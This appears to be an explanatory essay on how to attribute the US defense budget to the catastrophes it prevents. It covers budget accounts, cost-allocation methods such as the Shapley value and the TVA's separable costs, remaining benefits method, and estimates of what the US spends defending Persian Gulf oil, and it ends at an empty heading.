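# Attributing defense budgets to the catastrophes they prevent

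## What does a defense budget buy, and how is it recorded?

A defense budget is the money a government sets aside each year to pay, equip, train and house its armed forces. The US defense budget is the largest in the world, at about a trillion dollars. Some of that money goes toward preventing catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or the invasion of an ally, and attributing the budget to those catastrophes means estimating that share. The US government publishes no such estimate, partly because the same money buys several things at once, and partly because officials designed the accounts to track purchases rather than the harm they prevent.

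### What the money buys

Economists treat national defense as a public good because protecting one resident takes nothing away from another, and people who pay no taxes are protected too. Benjamin Zycher, in his entry on defense for Econlib's online encyclopedia, adds that some spending labeled "defense" may contribute nothing to security, and some may reduce it by provoking other countries. The size of a budget therefore measures what a country puts in, and one has to look for the outputs separately.

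People usually think of a defense budget as buying deterrence. An adversary is deterred when it expects an attack to fail or to do it more harm than good. The same forces can fight if deterrence fails. They also assure allies, who might otherwise arm themselves further or come to terms with a hostile neighbor. Zycher notes that part of the US budget in effect protects foreigners and foreign-owned property. Defense spending also supports employment and industry. Contractors, their workers and towns with military bases all gain, which helps explain why Congress fights base closures. Some purchases also bring prestige to a country, a president or a branch of the armed forces.

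Officials name several of these purposes openly. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) sets out four aims: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden, and building up the defense industry, for which it requests over $100 billion. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025.) The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of War*, a chapter of the president's budget, gives creating American jobs as one reason for spending on critical minerals. Officials don't list prestige as a purpose, though the same chapter includes initial funding for a "Trump-class battleship". Zycher describes an older case, in which the Air Force tried for years to stop funding the A-10, a plane that supports ground troops well, and preferred to use faster and "more glamorous" aircraft for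 the job.

A single weapon can provide most of the things on this list. The Air Force is now buying the B-21 bomber, and *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) describes who wants it and why its cost is rising. The B-21 will carry a nuclear-tipped cruise missile, which makes it part of the nuclear deterrent, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, wants more than the 100 now planned. The commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific wants 200, presumably also for a conventional war against China. Congress has provided $4.5 billion to expand the capacity to produce the bomber, which is industrial policy as much as defense. American bombers also regularly fly alongside the air forces of Japan and South Korea, partly so that those allies can see them.

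The 2027 request includes $6.1 billion for the B-21. It is hard to say how much of that is for preventing nuclear war, because the money is a joint cost, meaning one that serves several purposes at once and that the government would still incur if it dropped only one of them.

### What the accounts show

Congress appropriates defense money by military service and by the kind of thing the service will buy. Military personnel covers pay and benefits. Operation and maintenance covers fuel, repairs, training and much of the civilian payroll. Procurement buys finished weapons, research pays for developing them, and construction covers bases and family housing. The Department of War's figures for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026, look like this in billions of dollars:

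| | Army | Navy | Air Force | Defense-wide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 77.3 | 66.8 | 52.7 | – | 196.9 |
| Operation and maintenance | 73.2 | 92.6 | 83.7 | 105.3 | 354.8 |
| Procurement | 30.1 | 100.4 | 73.6 | 15.1 | 219.2 |
| Research and development | 18.2 | 34.6 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 209.4 |
| Construction and housing | 4.8 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 24.6 |
| Revolving and management funds | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
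| Total | 203.7 | 303.6 | 292.8 | 208.9 | 1,009.1 |

(The Navy column includes the Marine Corps and the Air Force column the Space Force. Rows and columns may not add exactly because of rounding.)

The defense budget has no line for Taiwan, Russia or nuclear war. Even the spending on a single weapon is split across accounts. *Defense, 2027*, by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $11.1 billion for 2027 to buy, modify and sustain the F-35 fighter and $2.9 billion for research on it, while the pilots' pay comes out of the personnel accounts. Spending on a region is harder to isolate, because the large accounts, such as operation and maintenance, pay for activities in every region together. Delucchi (2007) tried to estimate what the United States spends on defending Persian Gulf oil, and started from the fact that the budget has no line for it.

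The Pacific is a partial exception, because each year the Pentagon publishes figures for a Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which total $11.7 billion in the 2027 request. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pacific Deterrence Initiative*, the initiative has no separate appropriation. The Pentagon picks items from its ordinary accounts and lists them together, and the list covers only some of what it does in the region. *Defense Budget*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found an inconsistent mix of programs in the lists for 2023 through 2025. So the $11.7 billion is not the cost of deterring China, and the initiative's total is probably not a steady fraction of that cost from year to year.

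The Department of War also publishes totals by theme, but the themes overlap, so adding them together would count some weapons twice. The $71.4 billion request for nuclear forces includes $6.1 billion for the B-21 bomber, which is also part of the $102.2 billion for "air power". The new Columbia-class submarine, which carries nuclear missiles, appears under both nuclear forces and "sea power".

### Budgeting by program

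Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, economists at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) that to choose sensibly among weapons, a government needs to know the full cost of each military capability, not just totals for pay, fuel and hardware. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller, and Hitch introduced what became the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System.

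The system regrouped costs by what the forces were for. Polaris submarines had been in the Navy's budget, and bombers and Minuteman missiles in the Air Force's. Hitch grouped them together as strategic retaliatory forces and projected their costs several years ahead to reveal programs that started cheap but became expensive later. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, could then compare them as alternative ways of doing the same job. His staff estimated how much of the Soviet Union's population and industry a given number of surviving warheads could destroy, and found that beyond a certain number each extra warhead added little. Enthoven and Wayne Smith describe this work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

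This was an advance, and the Pentagon still keeps program accounts alongside those Congress uses. Their main categories include strategic forces, general purpose forces, airlift and sealift, the guard and reserve, and special operations. But these categories describe forces, and a force can prevent more than one kind of harm. An aircraft carrier counts as a general purpose force whether it sails for the Taiwan Strait or the Persian Gulf. "Strategic forces" is the category closest to a specific catastrophe, yet the B-52, a strategic bomber, spent years dropping conventional bombs on Vietnam. Training, medical care, supply and administration have their own categories, which leaves much of the overhead (spending that belongs to no single mission) unassigned.

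Enthoven's measure of output was also incomplete. He could calculate how much destruction a missile force could threaten, but nothing in the program accounts could be used to estimate how much that threat lowered the probability of a war.

### The current totals

The latest full-year defense budget Congress has enacted is for fiscal 2026, and its size depends on what one includes. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) gives $839.2 billion for the main defense appropriations act, which became law on February 3, 2026. Congress funds military construction in a separate act, which brings the department's regular appropriations to $857.6 billion. The department's own total, the $1,009.1 billion in the table, also includes $151.5 billion from a budget law of July 2025. Congress appropriated that money for fiscal 2025 and gave the Pentagon until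 the end of fiscal 2029 to commit it, so an analyst could defensibly leave it out of the 2026 budget, making the total 15 percent smaller.

For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $1.45 trillion for the department, 44 percent more than the 2026 total. Of this, $1.1 trillion would come through regular appropriations and $350 billion through a separate bill. News reports usually give $1.5 trillion, mostly because that figure covers national defense as a whole, which includes work outside the department such as building nuclear warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) puts the regular request on that broader basis at about $1.15 trillion.

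Congress has not agreed to any of these figures. The fiscal year opened under a stopgap law that freezes spending levels through December 11 (Hadley, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, 2026), and legislators were still negotiating on December 3. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the programs in that bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) quotes two experts who spoke to *The New York Times*. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute put the chance that Congress approves the $1.15 trillion at "zero", and Linda Bilmes of Harvard said the $1.5 trillion "didn't have any grounding in actual military need".

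Bilmes's remark also bears on whether a budget shows what a government will pay to avert a war. That reading assumes somebody set the budget's size with the war in mind. If the president chose a round number and Congress then bargained it down, the budget still records spending, but it is much weaker evidence of how anyone valued the risk.

### Where the budget stops

Each of these totals also depends on what counts as defense. The US budget groups spending into functions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the national defense function covers the Pentagon, the atomic energy programs that make warheads, and some defense-related activities elsewhere. It excludes medical care for veterans, although that care is a cost of fighting wars.

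NATO has its own definition of defense spending, which covers payments a government makes to meet the needs of its armed forces or those of its allies. It includes military pensions. Coast guards and paramilitary police count only to the extent that they have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy with an army. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies set a target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent must go to core defense under the existing definition. Up to 1.5 percent can go to protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and strengthening the arms industry.

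The looser category soon led to creative bookkeeping. Italian ministers suggested that a planned suspension bridge between Sicily and the mainland, costing about €13.5 billion, could count toward the 1.5 percent because troops might need to cross it. The American ambassador to NATO objected to counting bridges without military value, and the Italian government then said it did not plan to use defense money for the project. The Pentagon's 2027 request also includes, as homeland defense, $605 million for National Guard troops on duty in Washington, DC, under a program called the "DC Safe and Beautiful Task Force", though it is hard to connect that mission to preventing a war.

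### Average cost, marginal cost and the value of a life

Even after the boundary is settled, the cost of a unit of defense can be stated as an average cost, which is the total divided by the number of units, or as a marginal cost, which is what one more unit would add. Liang reports that the Navy expects to spend $146.4 billion on building 12 Columbia-class submarines, an average of $12.2 billion each. The Navy may buy three more. If the total includes design work that the Navy pays for only once, a thirteenth boat should cost less than $12.2 billion.

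Average and marginal benefits can differ in the same way. The first few submarines that could survive a surprise attack may provide most of the deterrence, and the thirteenth may add very little. Dividing the total cost by the total effect would then make the next submarine look much more cost-effective than it is. Someone deciding whether to move a billion dollars into or out of defense needs the marginal figures, but a budget total can give only an average.

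Overhead also complicates the cost side. Some analysts treat headquarters and shared support as fixed, so that dropping a mission would save none of it, while others assume it would shrink along with the forces. Delucchi takes the second view for the long run, when he thinks almost nothing is fixed except upper administration, such as senior staff salaries.

On the benefit side, US agencies normally value avoided deaths using the value of a statistical life. This is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, not on what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. In a worked example from EPA, the federal environmental regulator, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The group would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical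 life is $10 million.

The Department of Transportation's current figure is $14.2 million, with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million, as Kearsley reported in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026). EPA, however, has stopped putting a money value on some of the benefits of cleaner air, a decision that Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticizes as a break with decades of expert guidance.

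### Why people want a price from the budget

A defense budget is a tempting measure of what people would pay to avoid a nuclear war because, unlike survey answers, it is money that taxpayers actually spend, a trillion dollars a year. Some people want the figure to inform defense policy. Kavanagh (2026), in *The Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China*, argues that Congress cannot decide sensibly how much more to spend on countering China without knowing what it has already spent, and that taxpayers deserve to know what their money supports when domestic needs go unmet. Others want to use the figure to judge spending on other dangers. They argue that if a government pays so much to make a great-power war slightly less likely, consistency requires it to pay on a similar scale to guard against a pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. A further step is to divide the spending by the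 deaths it is expected to avert and compare the result with the $14 million per death that agencies use for road safety. For any of these purposes, the analyst must first choose a mission share, the part of the budget to charge to the catastrophe in question.

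## Why is there no single correct way to divide a shared cost?

Choosing a mission share is a form of apportionment, or dividing a budget among the purposes it serves. Economists and accountants have disagreed about how to do this since at least the 1930s, mostly over the costs of factories, farm products and dams.

The textbook case is a packing house that buys a steer and sells both its beef and its hide. Suppose the steer costs $2,000, the beef sells for $1,900 and the hide for $200. The packer makes $100 no matter how the $2,000 is divided between the beef and the hide. If an accountant splits the cost equally, the hide appears to lose $800. But a packer who stopped selling hides for that reason would lose $200 of revenue and still pay $2,000 for each steer. Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg use this example in a chapter of *Cost Allocation*, the collection edited by Young (1985). They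 also quote the economist George Stigler, who warned that dividing shared costs among products is irrational if it changes how much of each product a firm makes. Yet in a 1968 survey that the chapter describes, 306 of 346 companies charged shared costs to their divisions, and a close look at six companies showed that changing the method could change how the divisions ranked by performance.

### Three missions, one set of forces

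Military forces are less rigid than a steer, because a government can buy more or fewer of them for each purpose. Suppose that one set of forces serves three missions. A is deterring a great-power war, B is defending an ally in another region, and C is protecting shipping. The forces cost 90 (in billions of dollars a year, say; all the figures are invented). Planners also estimate what the government would have to spend if it wanted only some of the missions:

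| Missions served | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 90 |

The stand-alone cost of a mission is what it would cost if it were the only one served. Those costs are 60 for A, 50 for B and 30 for C, which add up to 140. The shared forces cost 90, so sharing saves 50. The incremental cost of a mission is what the government would save by dropping it and keeping the others. Without A the forces would cost 60, so A's incremental cost is 30. For B it is 90 − 70 = 20, and for C it is 90 − 80 = 10. These add up to only 60. The other 30 is joint cost, which the government would still pay whichever single mission it dropped.

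These figures limit what an analyst can reasonably charge to A. If A's share were below 30, the other missions would be paying for forces that exist only because of A. If it were above 60, A would be subsidizing the others, since a separate force for A alone would cost less. The same reasoning applies to pairs. A and B together should bear no more than 80 of the total of 90, so C should bear at least 10. Both the lower and upper limits are needed, because someone who checked only the incremental costs of single missions might charge 40 to C, although a separate force to protect shipping would cost 30. Game theorists call the set of divisions that respect every limit the core. In this example, shares in the core range from 30 to 60 for A, 20 to 50 for B, and 10 to 30 for C.

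The case for applying these limits to a defense budget can rest on fairness. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, studied 18 Swedish municipalities that could share a water supply. They justify the upper limit by self-interest, because a town charged more than its own separate supply would cost has a reason to leave. That argument doesn't apply to a defense budget, which a mission can't leave. But they regard the lower limit as a matter of fairness that holds even when cooperation is compulsory, and they show that the two sets of limits are mathematically equivalent when the shares must cover the whole cost.

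Simple rules can easily break the limits. The Swedish towns chose to divide costs by population. Under that rule, by the study's figures, the group around Malmö would pay 34.2 million kronor for water it could supply by itself for 20.8 million. An analyst who divides a defense budget by headcount, or by number of ships, could make the same mistake without noticing.

Sometimes no division respects every limit, either. Young describes three users for whom service would cost 6 for any one alone, 7 for any two together and 11 for all three. If no pair pays more than 7, the three pay at most 10.5 in total, which doesn't cover the 11. Serving all three together is still the cheapest option, since serving a pair and the third user separately would cost 13.

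The three missions have a core, which allows any share for A between 30 and 60. One official might say that the government bought the forces to deter a great-power war and that the other missions are extras. That official would charge A its full stand-alone cost of 60, then charge B the 20 and C the 10 that they add. Another might say that the forces were already there to defend the ally and protect shipping, so A should bear only the extra 30. The two officials agree about every cost in the table, but the first charges A twice as much as the second.

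### How the Tennessee Valley Authority divided its dams

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal agency that Congress created in 1933, and many of its dams serve navigation, flood control and electricity generation at once. Its founding law told the board to work out how much of the value or cost of certain dams and plants to charge to each of five purposes, including national defense. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a chapter on the agency's costs and benefits, TVA made seven reports on these allocations, and the seventh covered the 16 multipurpose projects it was operating in June 1945.

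People fought over the results because TVA's electricity rates were supposed to be a yardstick for private companies' rates. The less of a dam's cost TVA charged to power, the cheaper its power looked. Time's *Yardstick Explained* reports that Arthur Morgan, TVA's ousted chairman, accused a fellow director, David Lilienthal, of wanting to charge most of the expense to navigation and flood control. FEE's *The TVA Idea*, a later critique, notes that by July 1947 TVA had charged $153 million of construction costs to flood control, although the agency had valued its contribution to flood control at about $36 million.

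TVA said it relied on judgment rather than any one formula, but J. S. Ransmeier, who wrote a 1942 book about the agency, found that it did use a formula and then rounded the results. Engineers designed an imaginary system for each purpose alone, such as ten dams with locks for navigation, and estimated its cost. From each estimate they subtracted the cost of whatever in the real system served only that purpose. They then divided the joint cost roughly in proportion to the remainders. By 1945 the 16 projects had cost $562.8 million, of which $345.6 million was joint. TVA charged 30 percent of the joint cost to navigation, 30 percent to flood control and 40 percent to power.

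Water engineers later refined this into a method called separable costs, remaining benefits. The analyst first charges each purpose its separable, or incremental, cost. The analyst then finds the most worth paying for each purpose, which is the smaller of its benefit and its stand-alone cost, because it makes no sense to pay more for part of a shared dam than for a separate one. Subtracting the separable cost from that amount gives the purpose's remaining benefit, and the analyst divides the joint cost in proportion to the remaining benefits.

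Suppose each of the three missions has a benefit larger than its stand-alone cost. A's remaining benefit is then 60 − 30 = 30, B's is 50 − 20 = 30, and C's is 30 − 10 = 20, for a total of 80. A pays 30/80 of the joint cost of 30, which is 11.25, so its total share is 30 + 11.25 = 41.25. The same steps give 31.25 for B and 17.5 for C. The principle is that each mission should pay the cost it adds, plus a part of the joint cost that depends on how much more would have been worth paying for that mission.

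The shares depend on the assumed benefits. If protecting shipping were worth only 15, C's remaining benefit would drop to 5. Its share would fall to 12.3 and A's would rise to 43.8, although the forces and their costs had not changed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from a defense budget what preventing a war is worth, because the analyst must already know that value, or at least that it exceeds the stand-alone cost, to use the method.

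*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects (1943)* defends TVA's figures as approximately correct on the grounds that a large change in how the joint cost is divided makes a much smaller change in each purpose's share of the total. The arithmetic is right. In the three-mission example, moving a tenth of the joint cost from one mission to another moves only a thirtieth of the budget. But this is less reassuring when more of the total is joint. The joint share was 61 percent for TVA in 1945, and it is probably high for a defense budget too, because many forces can serve in several regions.

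### What game theorists made of it

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could use Shapley's principles to assign costs internally. To apply the rule to the three missions, imagine adding them to the budget one at a time and charging each with whatever it adds to the cost at that point. If A comes first, its charge is 60. If it comes after C, its charge is 70 − 30 = 40. There are six possible orders:

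| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 41.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

This average is called the Shapley value. It rests on the principle that no mission has a better claim than another to have come first. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that covers the whole cost and meets three conditions. Missions that affect costs in the same way must bear the same share. A mission that never adds to the cost must bear nothing. If an analyst divides two categories of cost separately, such as pay and fuel, each mission's two shares must add up to its share of the combined cost.

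Game theorists also went back to the TVA case. Ransmeier had proposed that no purpose, or group of purposes, should bear more than the cost of a separate project to serve it, and they recognized this as an early statement of the core. In *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, Heaney and Straffin (1981) gave the engineers' method a new interpretation, which Young summarizes. The separable costs, remaining benefits method divides the savings from sharing in proportion to how much of those savings would be lost if each participant left. The three missions save 50 by sharing. Without A they would save only 20, so A's departure would reduce the savings by 30. B's departure would reduce them by 30 and C's by 20. Dividing the 50 in those proportions takes 18.75 off A's stand-alone cost of 60, which gives the same 41.25 as before.

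Another rule, the nucleolus, finds the division that keeps whichever mission or pair is closest to its stand-alone limit as far below that limit as possible. Regulators of private companies often prefer something simpler. Oxera's *Allocation of indirect costs*, by an economics consultancy, describes dividing indirect costs in proportion to direct ones, and adds that no single approach is uniquely correct. If incremental costs stand in for direct costs, the rules compare like this:

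| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B and C as extras | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Joint cost in proportion to incremental costs | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 41.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| Separable costs, remaining benefits | 41.25 | 31.25 | 17.5 |
| Nucleolus | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| A last, after B and C | 30 | 50 | 10 |

Every row is in the core. The middle rows are close together, but that does not establish that A's true share is about 41. TVA's dams show the same pattern. With the cost figures that Young reproduces, the Shapley value charges power $194.0 million of the $412.6 million total, and the separable costs, remaining benefits method charges it $196.0 million. Any charge to power from $111.0 million to $250.1 million is possible within the core. The two rules start from the same cost estimates and neither treats any purpose as the main one, so their agreement is not independent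 evidence of what power's share should be. Someone who thinks that power was the reason for building the dams has no grounds to accept either figure.

Each rule can also give unreasonable results. Young takes a version of the TVA figures in which the dams cost more than expected, and adds a further overrun of $3 million. Under the separable costs, remaining benefits method, the charge to power falls by $169,000. Under the Shapley value, an overrun never lowers a participant's charge in this way, but on the same version of the figures navigation and power together pay $1.3 million more than a system for those two purposes would cost. Young proved that with five or more participants, no rule can always choose a division in the core when one exists and also guarantee that a rise in the cost of serving some group never lowers any member's share.

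### Can an apportionment be wrong?

Arthur Thomas, an accounting scholar, drew a harsher conclusion in two studies published in 1969 and 1974: every way of dividing a jointly produced amount is as justifiable as any other. He called such divisions "incorrigible", meaning that nobody could verify or refute them by looking at the world. He concentrated on depreciation, the practice of spreading the cost of an asset over the years a firm uses it. *Financial Cost Allocations* (Callen, 1977) explains his argument. An accountant might try to match each asset's cost to the revenue it brings in, but assets work together. In Callen's example, two projects would bring in 278 and 94 in their first year if a firm undertook only one of them. If it undertook both, they would bring in 450, and no fact settles which of them earned the extra 78.

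The joint cost of military forces seems to fit that description. An auditor can check whether the forces cost 90. Planners can estimate whether dropping A would save 30, and a government that dropped it would find out. But nothing anyone could inspect would show whether A's share is really 41.7 or 40.

Callen answers that some principles for dividing costs are reasonable enough for a profession to adopt, and that the Shapley value is the only rule consistent with them. Other divisions are then mistaken, but only to people who accept the principles. An official who believes the government bought the forces to deter a great-power war will reject the idea that no mission comes first, and an audit could not show that official to be wrong.

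Eckel objects that the arbitrariness of a division does not show that accountants should stop making it, because they could instead redefine what they are measuring until only one method fits. Thomas himself accepted that an arbitrary division can be very useful for a specific purpose. He called the range of amounts that different methods can assign to one recipient the "range of ambiguity". If the division has to stay in the core, that range for A is 30 to 60.

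### Fair shares, savings and credit

"The cost of preventing a war" can mean several things, some much better defined than others. It might mean the share of the forces' cost that should be assigned to preventing that war, or the money the government would save if it gave up that purpose. People also confuse both with the question of how much credit the forces deserve for the absence of war.

When a shared cost has to be billed, the right goal is a fair share. Allies who use a base together need to divide its upkeep, and a contractor with both military and civilian customers needs to decide how much overhead to charge the Pentagon. Verrecchia uses two cost allocation disputes before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals to show the trouble that follows when there are no established guidelines for choosing a method. In such cases the parties need a rule they can all accept, preferably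 before they know whom it favors, but they don't need to discover a true share.

A government deciding whether to keep a mission should compare the mission's benefit with what dropping it would save. Suppose deterring the great-power war is worth 35. Dropping A would save 30, so the government should keep it. An official who used A's Shapley value of 41.7 instead would conclude that A costs more than it is worth, and would give up a benefit of 35 to save 30.

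A government has to calculate savings for each decision, because the savings from dropping missions separately don't sum to the savings from dropping them together. Dropping A alone saves 30 and dropping B alone saves 20, but dropping both saves 60, since protecting shipping alone costs only 30. A government that had no forces and wanted only A would pay the stand-alone cost of 60. Savings also depend on how long one waits, since a government can cancel an exercise this year but may need several years to close a base. Estimates of what the United States spends on defending Persian Gulf oil depend on such choices.

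Credit is harder to divide, especially when several causes would each have been enough to prevent the war. Suppose a submarine fleet and an army stationed abroad would each deter an attack without the other. With neither, the chance of war this year would be 10 percent. With either or both, it is 2 percent. If the government scrapped either force and kept the other, the risk would stay at 2 percent. By that test neither force prevents anything, although together they reduce the risk by 8 percentage points. If each force instead gets credit for what it would have achieved alone, the credits add up to 16 points, twice the actual reduction. The Shapley value would split the credit equally here, giving 4 points to each force and the correct total. But no decision open to the government would change the risk by 4 points, because scrapping one force would leave it unchanged and scrapping both would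 raise it by 8.

The opposite happens when each cause is necessary. If missiles deter an attack only together with a warning radar, then removing either one loses all 8 points, and the separate effects again add up to 16.

In practice nobody knows that one force would be enough, so the second has some value as a backup. Suppose an adversary has a 10 percent chance of attacking unless deterred, and each force independently has a 90 percent chance of deterring it. One force lowers the risk of attack to 1 percent, and adding the second lowers it to 0.1 percent. The first force therefore removes 9 percentage points of risk, and the second removes 0.9. Assuming independence probably overstates the second force's value, because an adversary who misjudges one force may well misjudge the other. Causes outside the defense budget may also be enough on their own to prevent an attack. An adversary might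 fear losing trade, or might never have wanted to attack.

Arguing about credit is reasonable when writing history or giving praise, but someone setting a budget is better off comparing both the risk of war and the costs with and without the specific forces under discussion. If the cost is the 30 that the government would save by dropping A, the effect has to be the rise in risk when it drops A but keeps the forces for B and C, which might still deter some attacks. Dividing 30 by everything the full 90 prevents would make the forces look three times as cost-effective as they are.

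## How have analysts divided the budget by region and adversary?

Analysts have often estimated the cost of one regional mission, the defense of the Persian Gulf. Most of them wanted to know whether drivers pay the full cost of their fuel, because if American forces are in the Gulf to keep oil flowing, part of the defense budget is a hidden cost of driving. Delucchi and Murphy (2008) reviewed the estimates in *US military expenditures to protect the use of Persian Gulf oil*. They ranged from about $0.5 billion to over $100 billion for the yearly peacetime cost, and from almost nothing to more than a dollar for the military cost of a gallon of motor fuel.

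Regulators have had to pick a number from this range to weigh the costs and benefits of fuel economy standards. According to SAFE's *The Military Cost of Defending the Global Oil Supply* (2018), EPA and the federal highway safety agency used zero. SAFE (Securing America's Future Energy), which campaigns to reduce American dependence on oil, wanted them to use at least 28 cents a gallon.

### The Pentagon's incremental count

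The lowest estimate is the Pentagon's, which GAO reported in 1991. According to Delucchi and Murphy, the Pentagon counted only forces and programs that it would eliminate immediately and entirely if the United States had no interests in the region. It left out overhead and any force that also served another region. By their account, the total for fiscal years 1980 through 1990 was $4.7 billion, or less than $0.5 billion a year.

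The same report, GAO's *Southwest Asia* (1991), also includes much larger figures. The Pentagon estimated that it had spent $21.4 billion on activities directly related to missions specific to the region, $5.8 billion on activities oriented mainly toward the region, and $272.6 billion on programs that it could use there but also wanted for other places. The $4.7 billion presumably covers a narrower set of programs than the $21.4 billion. The three estimates total about $300 billion, or about $27 billion a year. The report can therefore support a figure of $0.4 billion a year or one more than 60 times as large, and nearly all of the difference is spending on forces that serve several regions.

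Later analysts attributed different amounts of this pool to oil, according to RAND's *Imported Oil and U.S. National Security* (2009). The Congressional Research Service concluded in 1992 that the government would have paid for nearly all of these forces even with no oil to protect. It attributed only $71 billion of the period's spending to oil, or about $13 billion a year in 2009 dollars. David Greene and Paul Leiby thought it unreasonable to exclude all of the cost of keeping forces ready for the region. They added back about a third of certain Air Force and Navy operating costs, along with what the United States itself paid for the 1991 Gulf War, which brought their estimate to $24 billion a year.

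An incremental count can correctly answer a narrow question. In 1987 the Navy began protecting 11 Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag during the Iran–Iraq War. GAO's *Additional Costs to Government* (1987) gives the services' estimate that this would add $69 million to their costs from July through September. Someone deciding whether to start the escorts needed that figure. But it leaves out the cost of the warships, crews and bases the Navy already had, so it is a poor guide to what the United States could save by ending its defense of the Gulf.

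Delucchi and Murphy argue that the Pentagon's method works for that larger question only if three things are true: the Pentagon sizes its shared forces for the biggest regional threat, and that threat isn't the Gulf; it prepares for only one regional crisis at a time; and none of the shared programs includes anything specifically for the Gulf. They doubt that all three were ever true. The second was false at least in the 1990s, when, according to RAND, the Pentagon structured its forces to fight two major regional wars, one of them explicitly in the Gulf region.

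Earl Ravenal, a specialist in military spending, charged that the Pentagon changes how it calculates costs to suit its argument. He said it states its costs in full when it wants to justify its whole budget or show allies that the United States carries too much of the burden. When somebody proposes cutting a unit, it claims the cut would save "only the tip of its marginal costs". Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led Pacific Command, told SAFE that if the military puts a number on a mission and then stops doing it, it opens itself up to calls for budget cuts.

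Operation Desert Shield, the deployment that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, shows how far apart full and incremental costs can be. GAO's *Cost and Financing of Operation Desert Shield* estimated that keeping the forces in place through fiscal 1991 would cost $30 billion more than normal, on top of a baseline cost of $100 billion. Both the incremental cost of $30 billion and the full cost of $130 billion, which includes having the forces as well as sending them, are legitimate figures. Ravenal objected to switching between the two kinds of number depending on the audience.

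### Divisions, war plans and aircraft carriers

Ravenal's own estimate uses a single ratio, the share of the country's land divisions assigned to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gulf. That share was four of 17, or 24 percent. He assigned the Gulf the same share of the cost of all general purpose forces, including ships, aircraft and overhead, and got $50 billion for fiscal 1992. The method is easy to check and repeat, but it is accurate only if the Navy and the Air Force divide their effort among regions as the Army does, and there is no particular reason they should.

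William Kaufmann and John Steinbruner used the Pentagon's annual reports and assessments of military balances to list the contingencies it was planning for in each region. They then worked out which forces each contingency called for and divided the budget accordingly. The Gulf's share was $64.5 billion for fiscal 1990. This method is closer to how planners decide how many forces to buy, but some forces appear in several plans. RAND points out that some of the units that drove Iraq out of Kuwait were also integral to the war plans of other regional commanders. Anyone dividing the budget has to decide where to charge such units.

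Milton Copulos started from Central Command's costs, which he put at $71 billion to $86 billion a year. He assumed that 70 percent of the command's activity was directed at the Middle East and added $1.6 billion of other costs, for a total of $52 billion to $62 billion in 2003. In *Time Bomb*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Conry (1996) put the cost of Gulf security at about $40 billion a year.

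Most of the estimates that Delucchi and Murphy found for the late 1990s were between $40 billion and $60 billion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the figures come from reviews of earlier literature or lack full documentation. The highest estimate, $120 billion, comes from analysts who attributed a quarter of the military and intelligence budget to Middle East oil without explaining why.

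Kretzmann (2010), in *"Trillions" to defend oil supply*, describes how Roger Stern, an economic geographer at Princeton, got a far larger total by tracking aircraft carrier deployments. Stern held that carriers are in the Gulf only to secure oil, and he estimated that patrolling it cost $7.3 trillion from 1976 to 2007, an average of $228 billion a year. SAFE had reason to welcome a high number but rejected this one. It objected that Stern had used naval deployments to divide the whole defense budget among regions, which grossly exaggerated the forces protecting oil. His figure for 2008 was about $500 billion, more than the Pentagon's entire base budget (its budget without war funding), which would leave nothing in that budget for Europe, Korea or nuclear deterrence. Carrier movements don't show which wars the other services were preparing for.

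Ravenal and Stern each used one kind of force to represent all the others. The share of conventional forces attributed to the Gulf is a quarter when measured by divisions but nearly all when measured by carriers.

SAFE excluded the estimates by Stern and the Congressional Research Service as too extreme and averaged the figures from six other studies to get $81 billion a year. That average is a poor way to resolve the disagreement because it counts Delucchi and Murphy twice, at the top and bottom of their range, and mixes their estimates, which include an allowance for wars, with peacetime ones.

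### From the Gulf to the gas pump

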